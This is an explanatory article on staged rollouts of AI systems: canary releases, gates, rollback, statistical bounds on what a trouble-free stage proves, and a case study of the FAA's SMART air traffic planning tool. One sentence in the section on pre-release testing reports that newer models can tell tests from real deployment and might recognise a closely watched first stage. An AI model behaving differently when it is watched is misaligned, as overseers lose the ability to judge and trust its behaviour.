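# Staged rollout of AI systems in live operation: what it can and cannot guarantee

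## What a staged rollout is and what it is meant to do

In a staged rollout, the operator puts a system into live use in successive steps, each larger or less restricted than the last. In 2014, for example, Facebook gave new versions of its software to its own employees first, with every new feature switched on, to find problems early. Other users got the new version later. *Canary Release* (2014), an article on the programmer Martin Fowler's website, describes Facebook's method and treats the general practice as already well established in software. Companies that develop and run AI systems now use staged rollouts too.

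Each step in the rollout is called a stage, defined by who uses the system, where they use it, which functions are on, and how much authority the system has. A gate is the decision on whether to move from one stage to the next, together with the criteria for that decision. Exposure is the amount of live use (requests, patients, miles, flights) in which a fault could do harm. A stage with two hundred users and a stage with two million may run identical software but differ in exposure.

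### The dimensions of a rollout

Operators most often divide a rollout by share of users. An operator can pick a random sample, start with its own staff, or choose people by their profile. A random sample best resembles the eventual users. Staff report faults readily, but they know the product and may not use it the way outsiders would.

Operators also stage rollouts by region or brand, switching the system on in one before the rest. This limits any problems to an area that a small team can monitor. However, success in one region or brand is evidence of success in the next only to the extent that the two are similar.

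A rollout by function holds back some of what the system can do. OpenAI did something close to this in 2019 with its language model GPT-2. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) recounts that the company released four sizes of the model over nine months, from smallest to largest, and studied possible harms with outside partners in the meantime. A rollout can also be limited by time of day. A call centre might at first run a chatbot only in office hours, when staff can take over conversations that go wrong, but it would not then learn how the bot performs at night.

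Authority is the dimension that matters most for AI, because the same model can sit behind a screen that nobody reads or can move money by itself. Take a system that handles refund requests for a shop:

| Authority | What happens to a refund request | What this level leaves untested |
|---|---|---|
| Record only | A clerk decides; the system logs what it would have decided | Any effect of its output on people or accounts |
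| Advise | The clerk sees the system's suggestion, then decides | How the system does without the clerk's corrections |
| Act with approval | The system prepares the payment; the clerk confirms it | What happens when nobody checks |
| Act alone | The system pays; the clerk reviews samples and complaints afterwards | Larger volumes and new conditions |

GitHub's *Safe Rollout*, guidance from the code-hosting company for automated workflows that can change a code repository, sets out a similar ladder and is precise about what each rung answers. A preview of the proposed changes is enough when the main worry is poor judgment. It cannot reveal faults in the act of writing, such as two runs that collide, a duplicate entry or a missing permission. For those GitHub recommends letting the workflow make real changes to a disposable copy. (GitHub calls this "shadow evaluation", which differs from shadow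 mode as defined below.)

An operator can expand a rollout in several ways at the same gate, for example by adding users and giving the system more authority. This saves time, but if a problem follows, it is harder to tell which change caused it.

### Shadow mode, canary release, gate and rollback

In shadow mode, the system runs on live inputs while its operator records the outputs without using them. Hospitals call this a silent trial. It shows how the system's answers on real cases compare with what people or the older system decided, but it does not test what happens once somebody acts on an answer. The comparison is also reliable only if the records are. GitHub advises teams to store each prediction at the moment of decision, because reconstructing it later from logs is unreliable. It also advises them not to treat every later human edit as the correct answer.

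A canary release gives a new version to a small share of live traffic and compares it with the old one. Engineers install the new version on a few servers that have no user traffic yet, direct a small group of users there, and add servers and users as their confidence grows. This shows how the new version handles real requests and, as the load rises, whether the machines have enough capacity. It does not test for problems that appear only at full scale, only among users outside the sample, or too slowly to show up during the rollout. *Canary Release* describes a rollout of minutes or hours, which is long enough to reveal crashes and error messages, but a wrongly refused benefit claim might not come to light for weeks.

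During a canary release, the old and new versions run side by side and may interact. This mixed state brings its own risks. For example, both versions may read and write the same database, so the database has to support both until the last user has moved to the new version. The mixed state lasts longer for software on people's own phones, because its maker has less control over when each person upgrades.

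A gate checks whether the results so far meet criteria set in advance. It does not test anything those criteria leave out. The Australian government has one such gate for AI agents, which are systems that plan and act with little human involvement. Rules from the Digital Transformation Agency, the government's adviser on digital standards, bar agencies from taking an agent past early design or experiment until they have confirmed that data quality, governance and security are fit for the agent's level of autonomy. This gate covers data, so an agent could pass it and still make bad decisions.

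Rollback means returning to the previous version, or to operating without the system. In a canary release, it can be as simple as sending users back to the old servers. The same agency's *Statement 36* recommends automatic rollback for critical failures that the operator has defined in advance, and leaves other failures to human judgment. Rehearsing a rollback shows whether the old arrangement still works, but not whether anyone can repair what the system has already done, such as moving money out of an account or emailing the wrong person.

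### Three purposes that people run together

*Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024), a catalogue of safety measures for general-purpose AI, argues for gradual release. The developer begins with selected customers on a hosted service, where it can update or withdraw every copy with little disruption, and gains time to watch for problems. If a vulnerability turns up, the harm may be smaller than if the developer had released a more capable version with the same flaw.

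That passage describes three benefits of a staged rollout: it limits the harm from a fault that nobody has found yet, provides evidence about the system, and keeps the rollout reversible. People seldom separate these benefits, probably because they often occur together. But each depends on different arrangements, and an operator can have one without the others.

Suppose a chain of 500 pharmacies buys an AI tool that checks prescriptions for dangerous combinations of drugs. Each shop fills 200 prescriptions a day. The chain starts with five shops, so the tool sees 1,000 prescriptions a day instead of 100,000. Suppose too that the tool has a fault nobody knows about, and misses a dangerous combination once in every 1,000 prescriptions. The expected number of misses is

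fault rate × prescriptions per day × days until the chain switches the tool off.

If it takes ten days for anyone to notice and act, the small stage limits the harm to about 10 misses, compared with about 1,000 in a full launch.

The size of that benefit depends on how the chain discovers the problem. If it investigates only after learning of the tenth miss, there will be ten misses either way, over ten days in five shops or under three hours in 500. The small stage then reduces only the number of misses between the alarm and the switch-off. If that takes a day, there will be one more miss in five shops, compared with a hundred in 500. Staging prevents the most harm when discovery or reaction takes time and the harm grows in the meantime.

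Now suppose that the five shops keep no record of what the tool flagged or what the pharmacists corrected, and a month passes without complaint. The chain has limited its losses but learned almost nothing, because it cannot tell whether the tool caught every dangerous combination or missed some that nobody noticed. Suppose also that the chain cancelled the licence for its old checking software on the first day. If the five shops stop using the tool, they will have to check by hand. This rollout serves the first purpose and fails the other two. A launch in all 500 shops overnight, with complete records and the old software on standby, would do the reverse. It would provide plenty of evidence and be easy to undo, but it would put every customer at risk from the first morning.

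Even with perfect records, the five shops will miss some faults. They fill 30,000 prescriptions in thirty days. If the tool confuses two drugs with similar names once in 100,000 prescriptions, the expected number of such errors in the whole stage is 0.3. This is a rare fault, meaning one expected less than once in the amount of use a stage provides, and a month without errors is weak evidence against it. A common-cause fault strikes many units at once because they share software, data or support. If every shop draws on one central list of drugs, a corrupt update to that list reaches all of them in the same minute. The first stage limits the harm to five shops, but after the last stage the update affects all 500, even though the chain added them gradually.

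A rollout can also become irreversible without any decision by the operator. In 2022 Stability AI first offered its image generator Stable Diffusion as a hosted service and planned to release the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) later. According to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, the weights leaked 12 days after the hosted release began. A company can shut down its own service but cannot recall copies from other people's computers. After the leak, Stability AI could no longer limit who used the model or reverse the rollout, whatever it had learned in those 12 days.

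### How staging differs from testing before release

Testing before release happens away from the people and equipment that a fault could harm. The Digital Transformation Agency's *Statement 34* recommends a "staging environment", a copy of the live set-up in which engineers measure the system against predefined metrics. Despite its name, this is not a stage in the sense used here. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and eight partner agencies, sets out an order of work for dams, water plants and other sites where computers control physical processes. Operators begin on equipment built for testing, then move to more realistic trials that include real hardware. Only after sufficient testing there do they move the system into production "for additional testing",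 which shows that the agencies regard the first period of live use as a continuation of the tests.

One reason to stage a rollout is that live inputs differ from test data. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) points out that test conditions depart from real use to varying degrees, so evaluations miss risks from new tasks and new fields of use. Live inputs also keep changing. CISA warns of model drift, a gradual loss of accuracy as a system meets data unlike its training data, for instance after a factory changes its production process. A successful stage may therefore be weak evidence of how the system will perform months later.

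Bengio and colleagues report that it has become more common for newer AI models to distinguish tests from real deployment, so dangerous capabilities could go undetected before release. Ordinary software does not have this problem. A staged rollout partly addresses it by showing how the model behaves in real use, but a model that can recognise a test might also recognise a closely watched first stage.

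An AI system can also change how its operators work. CISA warns that operators who rely on one may miss critical safety information when the system misses it, and may lose the skill to run the equipment by hand. False alarms can distract them and lead to further mistakes. Neither a test on stored data nor shadow mode can show these effects, because nobody acts on the output in either. CISA wants every AI-enabled process to have a fallback to conventional automation or manual control. Rolling back to manual control is unlikely to work well if the operators have not practised for a year.

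### Staging as official advice

Governments have begun to write staging into their rules. On 31 July 2025 the Digital Transformation Agency (2025) released an AI technical standard for Australian government agencies. To meet the standard, an agency must satisfy its required criteria, one of which is to "apply strategies for phased roll-out" (criterion 117, *Statement 35*). An explanatory note suggests splitting traffic between the old and new versions or starting with a subset of users, to detect issues before full deployment. Such notes are not mandatory unless the standard specifies otherwise.

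The standard treats the three purposes unequally. It requires phased rollout (criterion 117) but only recommends the rollback criteria in *Statement 36* and the criteria on the test environment. An agency could therefore satisfy criterion 117 without a tested way to roll back. The overview of the standard's June 2026 addendum for AI agents lists no new criterion for deployment, so criterion 117 applies to agents unchanged. The addendum does require human oversight, and its guidance on that requirement includes a way for people to intervene in irreversible or high-risk actions.

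On 1 May 2026, six cyber security agencies from Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom published more specific advice on agents in *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*. They recommend restricting an agent's actions, increasing its access and autonomy in phases, and evaluating it continuously to decide when to widen its scope and when to withdraw autonomy. For now, they recommend using agents only for low-risk tasks, and they prioritise reversibility over efficiency gains.

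More than 100 experts contributed to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, with guidance from nominees of over 30 countries and international organisations. The report makes no policy recommendations. Bengio and colleagues list staged release to limited user groups among the ways developers manage risk, because it leaves more options open if misuse or unexpected harm occurs. They also note a lack of evidence on how well risk mitigations in general work in real-world conditions.

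Expert opinion of staged rollout is moderately favourable. *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 76 experts on 27 measures, including staged deployment, which starts with few users and applications and widens access as monitoring increases confidence. At least 91% of the experts considered each measure technically feasible. The eight priority measures included audits and risk assessments before deployment, but not staged deployment. These findings reflect what experts expect to work, which is weaker evidence than a record of rollouts that caught or missed real faults.

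Neither criterion 117 nor the six agencies' advice on progressive deployment specifies how many users the first stage should have, how long it should last, or how few failures would justify moving to the next stage. The operator has to decide these things, and the decisions determine how much the operator can learn from a stage.

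## What a trouble-free stage proves

A stage can end without a recorded failure because the system is sound or because the stage was too small to reveal a fault. The record looks the same in both cases. The operator can calculate with simple mathematics which failure rates a clean record makes implausible and how likely the next stage is to go equally well.

### The rule of three

Take n uses of a system, and assume that each fails with the same probability p, whatever happened in the others. One use succeeds with probability 1 − p, so all n succeed with probability

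(1 − p)^n.

If p is large, this probability is tiny and a clean record would be a surprise. By convention, statisticians rule out any failure rate that would produce such a clean record less than 5% of the time. The borderline rate solves (1 − p)^n = 0.05. Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n.

By the rule of three, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate after n uses without a failure is about 3/n. In the pharmacy example, 30,000 prescriptions without an error rule out error rates above 1 in 10,000 with 95% confidence. A tool that confuses two drugs once in 100,000 prescriptions would still have a 74% chance of completing a stage of that size without an error.

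The bound means only that a clean stage would have been unlikely if the true rate were above 3/n. It does not mean, as people often assume, that the true rate has a 95% chance of being below 3/n. That probability also depends on what the operator knew beforehand, which the rule of three does not account for.

Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock, in *Driving to Safety* (2016), applied the same reasoning to self-driving cars for the RAND Corporation, a US research institute. US road crashes killed 1.09 people per 100 million miles driven in 2013. To show with 95% confidence that self-driving cars do no worse, their makers would have to drive them about 275 million miles without a death (3 divided by 1.09 per 100 million). A fleet of 100 cars running day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to cover that distance. At the time, Google's cars had driven about 1.3 million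 miles in autonomous mode, and none of their 11 crashes had killed anyone. By the rule of three, that record ruled out only death rates above about 230 per 100 million miles, about 210 times the human rate.

Even a good car would probably fail this test. A car as safe as the average human driver would be expected to cause three deaths in 275 million miles, so it has only a 5% chance of driving that far without one. A car twice as safe has a 22% chance. If some deaths occur, Kalra and Paddock calculate that measuring their rate to within 20% would take the fleet 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years. Testing for more frequent events takes much less driving. Human drivers have 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, so about 4 million miles without an injury would be enough to show that a car matches that rate.

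### Whether the next stage will also be clean

At a gate, the operator may care less about the exact failure rate than about the chance of completing the next stage without a failure. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) derived a formula for this chance in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*. Their Bayesian approach describes what someone believes about the failure rate as a probability distribution, called the prior before the evidence comes in and the posterior afterwards.

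Suppose the operator has no idea of the failure rate and gives every possible value the same weight. This is a flat prior. Let λ be the average number of failures per unit of exposure. The chance of no failures in n units is then e^(−λn). Multiplying this by the flat prior, and scaling the result so that the total probability is 1, gives the posterior n × e^(−λn). For any particular λ, the next m units are clean with probability e^(−λm). Averaging that over the posterior gives

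∫ n e^(−λn) × e^(−λm) dλ = n/(n + m),

where the integral runs from zero to infinity. After a clean month, the chance of another clean month with the same traffic is therefore one half.

A rollout might go to 1%, then 10%, then 100% of users, with a week at each share. If the 1% week counts as one unit of exposure, the 10% week adds ten more. After a trouble-free 1% week, the chance that the 10% week is also trouble-free is 1/11, or 9%. If it is, the operator has 11 units of evidence and faces 100 more units of exposure in the first week of full release. The chance that this week is trouble-free is 11/111, or 10%. The operator has eleven times as much evidence as before the 10% week, but the chance of a trouble-free next week is almost the same because the exposure in that week has grown too.

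To get a 90% chance of a clean week at full traffic, the operator would need 900 units of clean exposure, or about 90 weeks at 10% traffic. It could instead expand more slowly, keeping a 90% chance of a clean run at each stage by adding at most a ninth of all the exposure so far, but few companies would accept either plan.

A flat prior is very pessimistic. It gives a failure rate between 100 and 101 per unit as much weight as one between 0 and 1, so an untried system is almost certain to fail at once under this prior. Littlewood and Strigini concede that this is unrealistic. The prior is useful for showing how little a clean record proves when there is no other evidence.

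### Evidence from before the rollout

Nobody should switch on a system about which they know nothing. Testing, experience with similar products and the quality of the engineering all count, and in the Bayesian approach they change the prior. Littlewood and Strigini describe the prior with two numbers, a and b, and the chance of m clean units after n clean ones becomes

((b + n)/(b + n + m))^a.

Setting a = 1 and b = 0 gives the flat prior's n/(n + m). If a stays at 1, b acts as clean exposure the operator has already seen. Suppose the tests before release count as 89 clean weeks at a 1% share. After one real clean week at 1%, the chance that the next week, at 10%, will be clean is 90/(90 + 10), or 90%.

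The 90% is far better than 9%, but the live stage added almost nothing to it, since the same formula already gave 89/99, or 89.9%, before the 1% week. If the tests were unrepresentative, the 90% is wrong, and a clean week at 1% would not reveal the error.

Littlewood and Strigini give a more extreme example. After 1,000 hours of testing without a failure, an assessor wants to conclude that a system has an even chance of running for a million hours. Under one prior that would justify this conclusion, the chance is already 46% before the test begins.

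The same holds for cars. With strong enough prior evidence, the 275 million miles fall to 69 million, according to *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2022). But to use the smaller figure, someone must already be 90% confident that the cars are a hundred times safer than the target. The 69 million miles then raise confidence to 95% that the cars meet the target.

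A strong prior is also hard to justify. One possible source is the developer's record. If the developer's last n products all met their reliability target, and nothing else is known, the chance that the next one will is (n + 1)/(n + 2), so ten successes out of ten give 92%. Even this assumes that the new product is like the old ones, and Littlewood and Strigini note that software engineers have no convincing measure of similarity. Combining a good development record with a long clean test gives a better result than either alone, but in their judgment not dramatically better.

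### Letting the record set the pace

Bishop and colleagues use these ideas to decide how fast a fleet of self-driving vehicles can grow. In their method, which they call "confidence bootstrapping", a little confidence justifies a little operation, and if that goes well, it justifies more. The operator supplies a single prior number, the probability P that the system has no fault that could cause a mishap. A mishap is any event the operator wants to avoid, such as a fatal crash.

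The method assumes that every demand on the system, such as a trip or a mile, has the same unknown chance of ending in a mishap, and that one demand does not affect another. It also assumes that this chance will stay the same in future and that no mishap has happened yet.

The theorem behind the method comes from Strigini and Povyakalo's *Software fault-freeness and reliability predictions* (2013). With probability P the system has no fault and never fails. Otherwise it has one, and fails on each demand with some probability q. After T clean demands, the chance that the next U are also clean is

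[P + (1 − P)(1 − q)^(T + U)] / [P + (1 − P)(1 − q)^T].

The top line is the chance of getting through all T + U demands, and the bottom line is the chance of getting through the first T.

The operator does not know q, so Strigini and Povyakalo look for the value that gives the lowest chance of no failure in the next U demands. If q is close to 0, the fault will probably cause no failure in those demands. If q is close to 1, the fault would already have caused a failure, so a clean record all but rules it out. The worst value lies in between, where the fault could have caused no failure so far and still cause one soon. Strigini and Povyakalo prove that no prior with the same P gives a lower chance than this value does, so the operator gets a guaranteed minimum without having to describe its beliefs about q.

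Assuming that a faulty system would fail very often leads to a conclusion that is too optimistic, even though the assumption may seem pessimistic. Under that assumption, even a few demands handled without failure seem to prove that the system has no fault.

Suppose P = 0.5 and the next stage is as long as the record so far, so U = T. With x = (1 − q)^T, the fraction becomes (1 + x²)/(1 + x), which has a minimum of 0.83 at x = √2 − 1. An operator who gives the system an even chance of being free of faults, and then sees a clean year, can therefore expect another clean year with at least 83% probability, compared with 50% under the flat prior.

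If the next stage is ten times as long as the record, the same operator gets only about 60%. The table compares the flat prior with the values of P that Bishop and colleagues calculate.

| Next stage, as a multiple of all exposure so far | Chance it is clean with a flat prior | P needed for a 90% chance | P needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 83% | 0.26 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 50% | 0.67 | 0.82 |
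| 5 | 17% | 0.84 | 0.92 |
| 10 | 9% | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| 100 | 1% | 0.89 | 0.95 |

The method "does not create evidence out of thin air", as Bishop and colleagues put it. If the next step is small, a clean record and modest prior confidence together support a much stronger conclusion than the prior confidence alone. But for a hundredfold step, the operator needs to start with almost all the confidence it wants to end with.

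In one example, five vehicles run for 24 months without a mishap in a controlled place such as a mine or factory, which makes 120 vehicle-months. With P = 0.92, the operator can be 95% confident of five times as much further operation without a mishap, or 600 vehicle-months. Five vehicles would take ten years to use that up, but if ten more join every month, the fleet will use it up in about ten months. If the operator instead adds three a month for the first year and ten a month after that, the time left never falls below 15.4 months. An operator can therefore choose a growth rate that leaves enough time to react before the fleet uses up the operation it can be confident of.

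Nobody can plausibly claim a high probability that a self-driving car on public roads has no faults. Bishop and colleagues instead use the weaker claim that the accident rate is below some very small bound. In their example, the decision maker is 80% confident that the rate is at most one accident per 100 million kilometres, and wants a 90% chance of no accidents during the trial. The table's method then allows further driving of up to three times the exposure so far. One car drives for a month, three cars drive the next month, and nine the month after. After those 13 vehicle-months, the method allows 39 more, enough for the nine cars to continue for 4.3 months. The approximation is good for roughly the first 100 vehicle-months, or a million kilometres.

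### What the method does not deliver

Bishop and colleagues acknowledge that a single mishap destroys all the confidence the method has built up. They consider this reasonable early on, when a serious accident would be a strong warning. But a car that meets its safety target will still crash eventually. If the target is one mishap in N demands, a car that just meets it has a 10% chance of a mishap within 0.1 N demands and a 50% chance within 0.7 N. After a mishap, the method cannot distinguish a safe car that was unlucky from an unsafe one.

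A trouble-free stage also cannot show that a road car will be safe enough over its whole life. If the operator claims only that the failure rate is below a small bound, such as 1 in 1,000, the formula still predicts failures at that rate after a billion demands without a failure. The operator needs other evidence to lower the bound, such as more simulation or more verification of the software.

What a trouble-free stage proves depends heavily on P, but experts have little practice in judging such a number because they seldom learn the true failure rate of the products they assess. Early Space Shuttle software had a 1 in 67 chance per flight of failing to start properly, and the first version of the Ariane 5 rocket's control system was certain to destroy the rocket. Both had gone through expensive development and verification. In a later paper, *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt*,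 Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini cite the Boeing 737 MAX and Fukushima as examples of badly wrong assessments made before operation.

Some safety specialists reject the approach for public roads. *SCSC Talk* (2022), a talk abstract on the Safe Autonomy blog, argues that it exposes other road users to undue risk, whether it is justified by trouble-free miles alone or also by a claim that the system is "probably perfect". The abstract makes the same objection to phased deployment of software updates. It proposes instead building confidence in the safety case, the structured argument and evidence that a vehicle is safe enough. By contrast, RAND's *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016) suggests that cars might improve faster and save more lives overall if the public did not wait for proof, although a backlash after a crash could stop the industry.

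The objection is strong when the operator has no good grounds for P, because the people who share the road with the first cars then bear a risk that nobody has measured. When the operator does have good grounds, most of them come from the safety case, so the two approaches differ less in practice than they seem to. The calculation still helps set the growth rate, which a safety case does not determine by itself.

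### How much harm a fault does before someone stops it

So far the question has been whether any failure will occur. For many AI services, failures are certain and the operator wants to know how many there will be. Bishop and colleagues acknowledge this as a separate concern that their model does not yet cover. A simple formula gives a rough answer:

H = k + (fault rate × full traffic × share exposed × reaction delay).

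H is the expected number of times the fault occurs before the operator stops it, and k is the number of occurrences needed for the operator to notice it. The fault rate is the expected number of faults per use, full traffic is the number of uses per day after full release, and the reaction delay is the number of days between noticing the fault and switching the system off. As in the pharmacy example, staging reduces only the part in brackets.

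Suppose a fault would occur 100 times a day at full traffic, and the operator notices it after ten occurrences and needs half a day to react. At a 1% share, the expected harm is 10 + (100 × 0.01 × 0.5) = 10.5 occurrences. At full release, it is 10 + (100 × 0.5) = 60 occurrences.

This comparison favours the smallest possible stage only if the stage lasts until the operator notices the fault. At a 1% share, the fault occurs about once a day. A three-day stage therefore produces three occurrences on average, and the chance of seeing ten or more is about 0.1%, so the operator would almost always miss the fault and pass the gate.

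| Share exposed for three days | Average number of occurrences | Chance of reaching ten and noticing | Harm if the operator notices |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3 | 0.1% | 10.5 |
| 5% | 15 | 93% | 12.5 |
| 10% | 30 | over 99.9% | 15 |
| 100% | 300 | over 99.9% | 60 |

In this example a 5% stage is much better than a 1% stage, because it reveals the fault most of the time, and when it does, the fault occurs only two more times. An operator using a 1% stage would need to wait about 16 days for a 95% chance of noticing it.

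The operator could also try to notice faults after fewer occurrences. If one occurrence were enough to reveal the fault, the three-day stage at 1% would miss it only 5% of the time, because when the average is three failures, the chance of seeing none is 5%. This is another form of the rule of three. Online services compare versions automatically to catch common faults early, but a person who reads complaints once a week may need far more than ten occurrences to notice a fault.

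Missing the fault at 1% does little damage if the next stage is also small. If the operator starts counting afresh at 10%, the fault occurs about 18 times in total, three times in the 1% stage and 15 in the next. If the operator goes straight from 1% to full release, the total is about 63, slightly more than if it had skipped the 1% stage. A small first stage is useful against frequent or obvious faults, but the operator needs a stage in the middle to find less frequent ones.

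The formula assumes that all occurrences are equally serious and that the operator can tolerate the first k. Neither assumption holds when a single occurrence can seriously injure or kill someone, as in Cruise's robotaxi accident in San Francisco. Even with k = 1, the harm has already happened by the time anyone notices. For such faults, an operator has to rely on evidence gathered before the stage begins.

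### When the assumptions fail

These calculations all assume that each use fails independently of the others, that neither the system nor its environment changes, and that the operator notices every failure. Jones (2025), in a mailing-list message titled *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, quotes Strigini on Kalra and Paddock's argument. Strigini notes that it assumes no change in the car or in how people use it. He agrees with their conclusion if distance driven without an accident is the only evidence.

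Uses are never exactly independent. A car's software makes many decisions in a row about the same traffic, so one mistake makes another more likely. Bishop and colleagues think treating uses as independent is a tolerable approximation when mishaps are rare. The approximation is much worse when many uses share a cause of failure. Suppose the pharmacy tool goes wrong only in shops that use an unusual format for their stock list. Then 30,000 clean prescriptions in five shops amount to five trials, one per shop. The exact 95% bound for five clean trials is 1 − 0.05^(1/5), or 45%, so nearly half of the other shops could have the problem. Adding shops would give more evidence about that fault, but not about a corrupt update to the central drug list, because a clean month in 500 shops is still only one month of evidence about the list.

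Systems also change during a rollout, often because the operator has just fixed something. Littlewood and Strigini warn that there is no limit to how much worse a bad fix can make a system, so the record from before the fix does not automatically carry over. Successful fixes also improve reliability less and less. In their data from tests of a command and control system, the faults that remained seldom caused failures. Between the 40th failure and the 130th, the average time between failures rose less than fourfold, while total testing time rose almost twelvefold.

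For cars that receive frequent updates, Bishop and colleagues accept their model only for the short periods between upgrades. But they say that if the maker can show convincingly that an update does not reduce safety, it can count the old version's clean record as the new one's, and the result will err only on the side of pessimism. The operator of an AI system built on another company's hosted model may find it difficult to show this, since the supplier can change the model without showing the operator what it changed.

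Every gate that admits new users or places also changes the environment. The n/(n + m) formula treats the next 9% of users as if they were like the first 1%. Bishop and colleagues caution against using a summer's driving to predict a winter's, and point out that a single test vehicle cannot sample all the regions where a fleet will run. *CUBICS* (2026) addresses this by estimating a separate failure probability for each situation and updating it as evidence comes in. This shows the operator where evidence is missing, but leaves less evidence for each estimate. By the rule of three, 300 trips without a failure give an upper bound of 1% on the failure probability. If those trips are divided evenly among ten kinds of road and weather, each kind has only 30 trips and a bound of about 10%.

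A clean record is weaker evidence when some failures go unnoticed. If the operator notices only half of all failures, n clean uses count as only n/2, and the upper bound on the failure rate doubles from 3/n to 6/n. Kalra and Paddock report a gap of about this size for car crashes in the United States, where people report 190 crashes per 100 million miles but the estimated true figure is 382.

Even a complete count of failures may leave out details that matter. In *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, Salako and Muhammad (2026) consider a safety monitor that either lets a car carry out its planned move or intervenes. In their example, the monitor makes 50,000 decisions, including two needless interventions and two missed dangers. A coarse log would record four failures without separating the two kinds, although a missed danger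 is usually far worse than needless braking. They find that an assessor using such records can reach dangerously optimistic conclusions even when trying to be cautious.

Salako and Muhammad also point out that if the monitor brakes and no crash follows, this does not show that the car needed to brake, so the event cannot simply be counted as a success. Analysts have to simulate what would have happened without the braking, and the answer depends on their simulation. The same problem arises in any stage where people step in to correct an AI system.

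## The FAA's SMART air traffic planning tool, September to December 2026

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which runs air traffic control in the United States, began using an AI planning tool around Washington on 21 September 2026. The tool forecasts where there will be too many flights in the same airspace and suggests other routes and departure times. On 10 November the FAA extended it to the whole country. According to members of Congress, this was day 50 of a planned 90-day validation. By then the FAA had published some evidence that the tool saves time and fuel, but almost nothing about how often it is wrong.

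### What the tool does

SMART stands for Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes and Trajectories. Air Space Intelligence, a Boston company, is building it under a 12-year contract worth nearly $876 million. The contract also covers a replacement for the FAA's ageing traffic-flow system. *MODERN SKIES* (2026), the FAA's June press release announcing the contract, describes SMART as an enhancement within that replacement. KUNR's *Do AI and air traffic control mix?* reports that Alaska Airlines and other carriers already plan their flights with similar software from the company, Flyways AI.

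SMART combines about 200 streams of data, including weather, airline schedules, flight paths, airport capacity and controller staffing. It uses them to predict how many flights will need a given airport or stretch of airspace, and how many there will be room for. Suppose 40 flights are scheduled to cross part of Virginia between 5 and 6 p.m., but a line of storms will leave room for only 25. The tool would show the shortfall in advance and suggest which flights could go around the storms or leave at another time.

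Officials said at the launch that SMART would help them plan hours, days and weeks ahead, according to FedScoop's *FAA unveils AI aviation data tool in Washington airspace*. But Daleo (2026) reports in *FAA’s Rollout of SMART AI System Left Out ATC Union* that the FAA focused first on same-day delays, so the early weeks were a poor test of the longer forecasts.

All of this is planning, which is different from separation, the controllers' term for keeping aircraft a safe distance apart. Controllers handle separation minute by minute with radar and radio, and the FAA says SMART runs separately from the systems they use. FedScoop describes the tool as a way to cut delays and cancellations, not to improve safety. The FAA's fact sheet, *Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes, and Trajectories (SMART)*, distinguishes the two jobs less clearly. It says controllers are responsible for separation,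 then adds that SMART "helps them do that".

The two descriptions are compatible, because planning affects how many aircraft a controller has to handle at once. If a bad plan sent too many flights into one area, the controller could still slow or hold them, but would have more work and less room for error. A planning fault would therefore be much more likely to cause delays, late route changes or a 15-minute overload than a collision, so counting accidents would be a poor way to look for such faults.

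### How a recommendation reaches a flight

Suppose SMART suggests that a flight from Atlanta to Washington should pass west of a storm. According to AVweb, an aviation news site, FAA specialists in Washington analyse the data and decide what to forward to the Air Traffic Control System Command Center in Warrenton, Virginia, which manages traffic flow nationwide. The Command Center then sends the recommendation to the local air traffic control facility, whose managers decide whether to use it.

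The airline then gets a say. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Atlanta one of first to see new AI air traffic control tool* (2026) explains that the FAA sends accepted reroutes to the airline, which can decline them. The airline's dispatchers, who plan flights and support the pilots from the ground, would handle the change. (The newspaper has local controllers, not managers, making the facility's decision. FedScoop also describes a review by local leadership, as AVweb does.)

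SMART can therefore only advise. A bad suggestion would affect a flight only if three groups within the FAA and one at the airline all let it through. These checks make the rollout safer, but they also mean the results reflect the tool and its reviewers together.

### From three airports to 22 centres

According to Broderick's *FAA Expands On New ATC Software Deployment Details*, the FAA planned in June to start more narrowly, with a first demonstration focused on high-altitude airspace, where aircraft cruise between airports. It would expand from there as it validated the process. Rerouting is simpler at those heights because fewer aircraft are climbing or descending.

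The launch on 21 September covered the airspace around Reagan National, Dulles and Baltimore/Washington airports. Reports of the launch define it by region and do not mention an altitude limit. FAA Administrator Bryan Bedford said staff were already making "subtle trajectory changes" and sending weather advisories to the Command Center. Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy promised to "slow roll" the tool and said travellers might not notice a difference by Christmas. According to Daleo, the FAA planned to expand gradually across the country by 2027.

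In October the FAA added the Atlanta, Jacksonville and Miami regions. On 10 November it announced the expansion to all 22 air route traffic control centres, the facilities that handle flights between airports. The 90-day validation would otherwise have run until 20 December.

This last step would add about seven times as much exposure as all the earlier use of SMART. This estimate assumes that the three southern regions joined in mid-October, and it counts one region using SMART for one day as one unit of exposure. By 10 November Washington had contributed 50 units and the other three regions about 25 each, or 125 in total. Using SMART in 22 regions for the remaining 40 days would add 880 units. Under the method of Bishop and colleagues described earlier, an operator with a clean record who wanted 90% confidence in a clean run to day 90 would need to have been about 85% sure at the outset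 that the tool had no serious fault. The FAA may have had good grounds for such confidence, for example from the airlines' experience with Flyways AI, but it has not published them.

### What 180 reroutes show

The FAA released its first results with the November expansion. SMART had helped reroute 180 flights since the launch, or 3.6 a day, saving an average of 10 minutes and nearly 80 gallons of fuel per flight. The total savings were about 30 hours of flying time and 14,000 gallons of fuel. Rebecca Guy, the FAA's chief technology officer, told The Atlanta Journal-Constitution that the count had passed 200 by mid-November and that one flight had saved an hour.

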